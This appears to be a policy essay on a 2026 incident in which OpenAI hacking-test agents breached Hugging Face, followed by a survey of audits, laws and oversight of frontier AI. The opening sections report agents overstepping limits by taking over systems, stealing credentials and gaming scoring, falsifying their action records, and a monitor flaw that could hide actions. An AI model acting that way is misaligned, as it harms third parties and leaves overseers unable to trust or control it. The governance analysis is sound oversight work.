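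On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Hacking alerts are probably easy to dismiss during a test that requires agents to hack.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered. As with the 737 MAX, some people inside the company had seen the problem, but those deciding whether to continue had not heard about it or understood it. Within about a day of the restart,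 agents had built a new message board and were back online.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI linked the agents to the breach only on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own systems led it to stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised. OpenAI says that none of its customers' data was affected.

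OpenAI admits that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. It also found, looking back, that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that the training had rewarded them for it.

OpenAI normally uses automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors at recognising this kind of behaviour for its investigation, and they may do worse on the next incident. In a separate exercise that began on 21 July, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined the monitoring system as it then stood. They found a flaw that agents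 could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the test continued after the 27 June alert reached responders.

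### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents took four hours to find a way to produce the right code for any task. They continued because they thought the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing. Many agents had unsolvable tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed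 on the board were among those 198.

The two investigations differ slightly on the cause. OpenAI names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver, while METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Keeping answers off the internet would remove much of the incentive if OpenAI is right, but not if METR is, because an agent with an impossible task would still have a reason to tamper with the test.

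In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of what they did. The falsifications were small experiments and easy to notice, but safety staff and outside investigators depend on such records. METR also had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

METR usually gets free access to a developer's models, and this time the access was worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether the redactions had removed anything important. METR said they had removed nothing important beyond what the report marks. It also disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

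The questions the investigators did not examine were more limiting. Their agreement with OpenAI left out how well its safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the incident and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The agreed dates also excluded the training incidents in May, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the missed signs. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's side.

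### Harm before anyone decides on a release

Nobody at OpenAI had decided to let the research model out of controlled conditions, so a review tied to public release would never have taken place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk assessments to models the company had released, and covered internal models only "in some cases", where the risk came from a model getting around oversight. That exception fits what happened in July quite well, but its wording let OpenAI choose when it applied.

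The same model can also be more dangerous in a test than in a product. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is OpenAI's own figure, from a test built with knowledge of the incident. But a model without its safeguards, given hacking tasks that are sometimes impossible, would plausibly behave worse than one answering customers. A policy that concentrates on release therefore leaves out testing, one of the riskiest periods.

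Pre-release tests can miss faults even when the safeguards stay on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When staff began to use it, it failed in ways that the earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused their access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. Internal deployment exposed the problem while few people had the model, but only because the company was watching for it.

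METR favours judging the company rather than each model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to sell them, and approved what it could disclose. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically. Such a review would have covered a model like OpenAI's prototype, but even a quarterly one could have missed everything, because only sixty days passed between the first note in the store and the attack on Hugging Face.

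### A safety case before training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before each frontier run of reinforcement learning. Under the proposal, as described in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese news site IT之家, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Whoever leads the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

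The veto is stronger than any power the Safety Advisory Group has, and no manager can use it to force a run through. But the reviewers are still all employees and share the company's interest in training better models. Making incidents count in performance reviews should encourage managers to prevent them, but it also gives managers a reason to describe an incident as minor.

Automatic pauses would not have changed what happened on 27 June, because staff acknowledged that alert and then let the test continue. The 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted in August would have been more useful, because it puts the burden on the person who wants to continue.

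The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommended keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions and blocking a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. Such records would address the problem of falsified transcripts. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

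By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. This closes part of the gap in the May framework, but it would not have caught the agents behind the July breach, because their model was still in the research stage and was not due to leave it. Preventing a breach by a model at that stage depends on the safety case made before training and on containment.

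OpenAI has also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, and it keeps teams of its strongest models trying to break out so that staff learn of weaknesses first. It says it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It got more evidence of this on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the improved restrictions and reached an outside chatbot.

Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a version for the whole industry. Companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed limit of ability, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the requirement. Their proposal would set the limits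 partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

### Four embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to unreleased models and records. OpenAI announced its first four on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may see, depending on the assignment: saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents. They may also talk to the researchers responsible. Mowshowitz describes the individual agreements, which differ considerably.

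| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; a wider review of the monitors awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
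| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. Transluce will see some of the paperwork behind OpenAI's safety cases, and they plan a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

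Apollo has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves in advance the employees Apollo's team may question, though the team may ask to speak to other people. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

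Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning. If Apollo finds emails that prove it, it can report this. If it finds no proof and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims. But readers may guess that the withheld information is worse than it is, which gives OpenAI some reason to attest to minor failings.

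These terms are better than those of the pilot review that found the flaw in the monitors. In that review, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### Did Altman promise more?

In September Altman had said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

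He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project. All three see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised access, and "Nobody had a good answer". The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the wording of the promise and the published terms support their view. Their dismissal may also make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

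OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims they were checking. Developers also worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. Access can grow once the work starts. The METR and Redwood investigation of the breach began as a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more transcripts when the team pointed out gaps.

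OpenAI's defence is reasonable for claims already written down, such as that monitors would notice a model hiding its intentions, because an assessor can test them with the right models and data. It is much weaker for problems that nobody has yet recognised. In late May one team at OpenAI knew that agents were exchanging messages and getting online, but the leaders who needed to know did not understand it. An assessor restricted to approved colleagues and a fixed question would probably not have heard about it. One who could read ordinary conversations between staff might have, though there would have been a great deal to read. By this test OpenAI has not yet given the access that Altman described, even if what it has given is useful.

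### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced the assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that by failing to secure and monitor its tests, OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community as a whole, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the model mainly responsible never went on sale.

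Much of what happened is undisputed. OpenAI has itself reported that its agents escaped and attacked another company, that staff had seen earlier signs, and that its monitors were not running on the tests. Bonta goes further, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, that its public promises about safety were deceptive, and that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth first. He also says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. None of the news reports on the suit explains how the state counted them or how serious the others were, so readers can conclude little from the number alone.

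Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosures since the breach, including its report in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

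OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI company has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to users.

### What a judge could make of OpenAI's experts

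No rule requires a judge to defer to a private company's specialists. But the judge would have a larger role here than in an ordinary injury case, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a judge, rather than a jury, decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law.

A business can break that law by making statements that are likely to mislead the public, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. If OpenAI told the public that it ran its tests under strict control, its engineers' honest belief that the sandbox was secure would not be a complete defense.

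Knowledge is likely to matter more to the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against paint companies because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", involving impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. Its experts could truthfully testify that they had not known about the flaws the agents used in July. But the state could answer, as with the Nimrod's fuel leak, that the danger was foreseeable even if nobody predicted the exact route. Agents had already got online in May, and on 27 June responders had watched them use the store to move around the network.

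The written statements of OpenAI's specialists could therefore hurt the company more than their testimony helps it. OpenAI's estimate that monitors would have given more than a day's warning was partly meant to reassure the public that it has a remedy. In court, the same estimate could be evidence that an available precaution, which OpenAI was already using on much of its other work, would have prevented the harm.

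The judgment of OpenAI's staff would carry more weight if the state won and the judge had to decide what safe testing requires, because few outsiders know OpenAI's research systems well enough to design the controls. The judge could adopt OpenAI's September guidelines as the standard, order the company to follow them, and appoint an independent expert to check that it does. The court would then rely on OpenAI's staff to decide which controls are needed, but not to verify that the company had followed them.

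## Laws and agreements on who may vouch for a frontier model

California sued OpenAI under general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, which don't specify how an AI developer must test its models or who must check the tests. Several newer laws and agreements do. Some let developers vouch for their own models, while others let a government test them. No American or European rule in force in late 2026 formally requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a frontier model.

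### The developer's own word

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates most AI systems according to their use. Its "high-risk" uses include sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. A hiring tool built on a frontier model is high-risk, though the model itself is not.

Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of such a tool normally follows a procedure called internal control, in which its own staff compare the design, the documentation and the company's quality management with the Act's requirements. After signing a declaration that the system complies, the provider may sell it. The provider must keep the documents for ten years in case a national authority asks for them.

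The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their provider needs a certificate from an outside organisation that a national government has approved, unless the provider has applied official technical standards in full. Products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, still need it.

Internal control leaves more to the company than the FAA left to Boeing, whose representatives at least acted for the regulator when they signed. The Act allows this because companies sell many such systems, few outside bodies have experience assessing them, and a faulty hiring tool does less damage than a faulty airliner. The Act's preamble describes the small role for outside assessors as suitable for an initial phase. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring,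 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires any frontier model developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including those from internal deployment. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require it to use any.

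The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The rule also gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies they scored often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development.

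SB 53 partly counters this by requiring a developer to explain any important change to its framework within 30 days. Before this requirement, xAI and Google DeepMind revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and some commitments became weaker or vaguer without a clear reason.

When a law relies on developers' own statements, the state needs a way to learn if they are false. SB 53 relies mainly on whistleblowers for this. It protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to their managers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover lawyers' fees.

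SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents leaving each other notes in a software store would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not require anyone to speak up, just as Boeing's representatives had no duty to report what they knew about MCAS.

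### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

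The code requires developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

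The exception for similar models saves evaluators from repeating their work after every small update. But the developer makes the comparison, and its tests may miss what has changed, as OpenAI's tests did when it updated GPT-4o. The exception for failed searches is harder to do without while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it lets the developer decide how much concern the lack of scrutiny warrants.

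The code has probably widened the range of risks that companies assess. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that all signatories to the code agree to assess. OpenAI also lists loss of control, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's controls.

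Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these don't show whether a developer complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €500 million would risk a fine of up to €15 million, many times California's maximum for a single violation.

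These powers let the Commission overrule a developer's experts. But the Act doesn't require the developer to wait for the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission will usually be examining a model that people already use.

### Annual audits

Illinois has gone further than the other American states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July. Like California's law, it requires a published framework and reports on new models. It also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the framework rules. According to Wilson Sonsini, the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the size threshold.

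According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must have suitable experience, receive all the materials it needs, and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor also may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

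The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work. This is an improvement. For example, a framework might promise that automatic monitors will watch every hacking test. In 2026 only OpenAI could say whether its monitors were running during ExploitGym. An auditor with access to the logs would see that they were off, and the company would have to report it.

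But the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. If the framework says that monitors will run "as appropriate", the auditor may find nothing wrong. A compliance audit also doesn't establish that the model is safe. Audits of Britain's railway safety cases had the same weakness.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the California, New York and Illinois laws nearly identical apart from the Illinois audits, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed their shared approach as a de facto national standard. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

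Two other California bills from 2025 addressed the auditors. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have given companies a deference they lack in ordinary negligence suits. A jury that believed a witness who criticised a company's safety tests might still have had to find for the company, because a private certifier had believed the company's own expert. Supporters could answer that developers will not volunteer for strict checks without something in return. AB 1405, a more modest bill, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct.

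DLA Piper describes a similar proposal in Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Illinois law already allows for overlapping federal rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, state officials must list any federal rules, including rules on audits, that are at least as strict as the state's own, so that a company could satisfy both at once.

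### Review by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, almost two years after Anthropic and OpenAI, according to longform.social's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the hacking abilities of frontier models. Under the provisions quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency must develop a classified test and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's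 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

In practice the government used more pressure than that wording suggests. Anthropic had worked with officials to look for security flaws in Claude Fable 5, and the officials reportedly raised no objection when it announced the release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information. On 12 June, after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

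In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. He wrote publicly that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July.

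Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the government had given OpenAI permission to release a model. A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. If the official is right, the government made no decision that anyone could challenge. An agency that formally refused a licence would have to give reasons, and a court could review them, as the Supreme Court did in *State Farm*. When a company agrees to a government request, a court has no such reasons to review. Export controls don't solve this problem, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

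Little is public about how the officials judged the model. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) is about the lack of transparency in these reviews, which also covered Fable. The White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework. Semafor's *View* compares this unfavourably with drug approvals and car safety tests, which don't use secret methods. But it also says that the government probably doesn't have a mature method to hide, and that some secrecy about hacking abilities makes strategic sense.

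Classifying a benchmark can be reasonable, since publishing a list of the most worrying attacks would help attackers. The government could still publish which agencies tested a model, for how long, and whether they asked for changes. The FDA, for example, protects trade secrets but releases its reviewers' objections.

OpenAI was happier with the next review. In September, Altman called the government's voluntary examination of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A developer's satisfaction is weak evidence of how strict a review was.

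The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. If an evaluation took six weeks and the deadline was four, the developer could release the model before the evaluation was complete.

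### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Each company that signed the White House AI accord agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. It will also work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers.

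The accord covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages in May. Meta has signed it but not the EU code. But none of the accord's four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or delay a release because of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality.

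CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and administration officials agreed on deadlines. The companies will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees also aim to have met by then. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards that the auditors might check. Companies could use the month to let the auditors criticise the draft standards, or they could choose auditors first and then write standards that those auditors are comfortable with.

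### Who pays the auditor

In most of these arrangements the company chooses who will check its work.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who chooses the checker | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The provider's own staff | The provider | Only if the provider lets them |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The developer | No |
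| European Commission | Its officials or experts they appoint | The Commission | It can order a model's withdrawal |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | An annual auditor | The developer | No |
| U.S. government review | CAISI and other agencies | The government | Not formally |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator | The company | No |

An auditor that the developer selects and pays is an internal expert under the definition used for the Corps of Engineers' two reviewers. The Illinois ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor who owned shares in the developer, but it can hardly prohibit the audit fee. That fee may matter more for AI than for ordinary accounting. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so an audit firm that specialises in them would lose about a fifth of its possible clients if it lost one.

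Financial auditors faced this conflict of interest earlier. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit, giving independent directors the choice of auditor, and creating a public board to inspect the audits. These rules limit the conflict but don't remove it, because companies still pay their auditors. The accord's board committee could play a role like that of the independent directors, but no public board inspects the auditors of AI companies.

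The best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from a randomised trial of 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there hired private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59% did. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

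The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered on its own. A smoke reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgment that a model won't deceive its developer. Still, a state could assign AI auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team redo a sample of their checks. With about five companies to cover, the cost would be small. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that at this scale the government could also run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry.

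### Who can challenge management inside the company

Because outside auditors visit only from time to time while managers make decisions every week, Stelling and colleagues also scored whether the companies' own policies give anyone the job of challenging those decisions. No company scored more than 50%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia each scored 50% with different arrangements. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but lost marks because its leadership can decide without the group. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board that includes its head of technology risk and its general counsel. Nvidia interviews its engineering teams to get a fuller picture of what its models can do. Anthropic scored 25% because it asked for feedback at its own discretion and had no standing body to challenge its leaders. Its responsible scaling officer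 approves training and deployment decisions, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether he was meant to make those decisions or question them.

Boards had little formal part to play. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored highly for a board committee on risk.

Companies scored between 7% and 49% on governance as a whole, but one that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. On risk analysis, it would have scored only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to set up risk committees and audits, which AI companies have mostly not adopted, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. If this is right, AI companies have less excuse for poor governance than for their other failings.

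The scoring depends on judgment and measures only what companies promise in writing. SaferAI, whose staff did the scoring, also campaigns for better risk management. A company far from the frontier may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because it never expects to have to keep them, which may have inflated G42's score. For large developers, the accord now includes some of the missing commitments, such as an internal checking team and a board committee, but these are also only written promises.

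### The case for internal audit

An internal audit team checks an organisation's controls and reports directly to the board, not to the managers whose work it checks. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. Seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for saying that its policy falls under its normal independent audit. It was unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

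Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the possible work into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how a model behaves. At the system level, they would check the access controls, logs, monitors and incident response around the model. At the governance level, they would check who may approve a release, who may override the approval and how warnings are escalated.

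Checking models gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay releases and goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Controls and decision rights change more slowly, and much of the work of checking them needs only ordinary security and audit skills. Many companies already bring in outsiders to test models. The largest gap is in controls and decision rights, where OpenAI failed before the Hugging Face breach in its monitoring and its handling of alerts.

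The eighth commitment of the EU code requires a developer to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that the company's handling of systemic risk is adequate. The code doesn't say who that must be, so a company could choose an internal audit team, an outside firm or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which a chief audit executive on staff brings in outside specialists and controls how much secret material each of them sees.

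A company can damage the careers of its internal auditors, as Boeing could damage those of its representatives. Reporting to the board protects them only if the directors want to hear bad news. Gomez and colleagues also cite the concern that real independence is hard to keep in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An internal team therefore works better as a supplement to an outside auditor than as a substitute. The internal team can follow a problem for months, and the outside auditor can check whether the company responded to its findings.

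### Do outsiders know enough?

The strongest practical objection to outside review is that outsiders may lack both the skill and the access to judge frontier models. An auditor who doesn't understand the evidence will either demand pointless changes or accept what the developer's staff say, which leaves the public relying on those staff as before.

The American government's experience lends this some support. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post by a former White House adviser on AI, argues that companies could not learn what they had to do to get a release approved, because the administration didn't know either. The former adviser knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Officials had dismissed within days a new CAISI director with a background at OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of the agency's staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work.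 The post says it does not represent OpenAI's views, and OpenAI also disliked the review. CAISI did test GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, with OpenAI's experts on hand.

Much of the shortage results from choices that a government can change. It can pay more, stop dismissing qualified people, and hire former employees of the developers, though they may still own shares or hope to return. Access also depends on the law. An Illinois auditor will have a right to the materials it needs, whereas OpenAI's embedded assessors each negotiated their own terms.

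Developers have a stronger argument for limiting outside access when they cite security. Every outsider with access to a model's code gives spies another person to bribe or hack, and a stolen model could do more harm than a sloppy test. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises, for limited periods, and see the most sensitive material only when they need it to answer a question, though this arrangement also leaves the developer's staff in control of the room.

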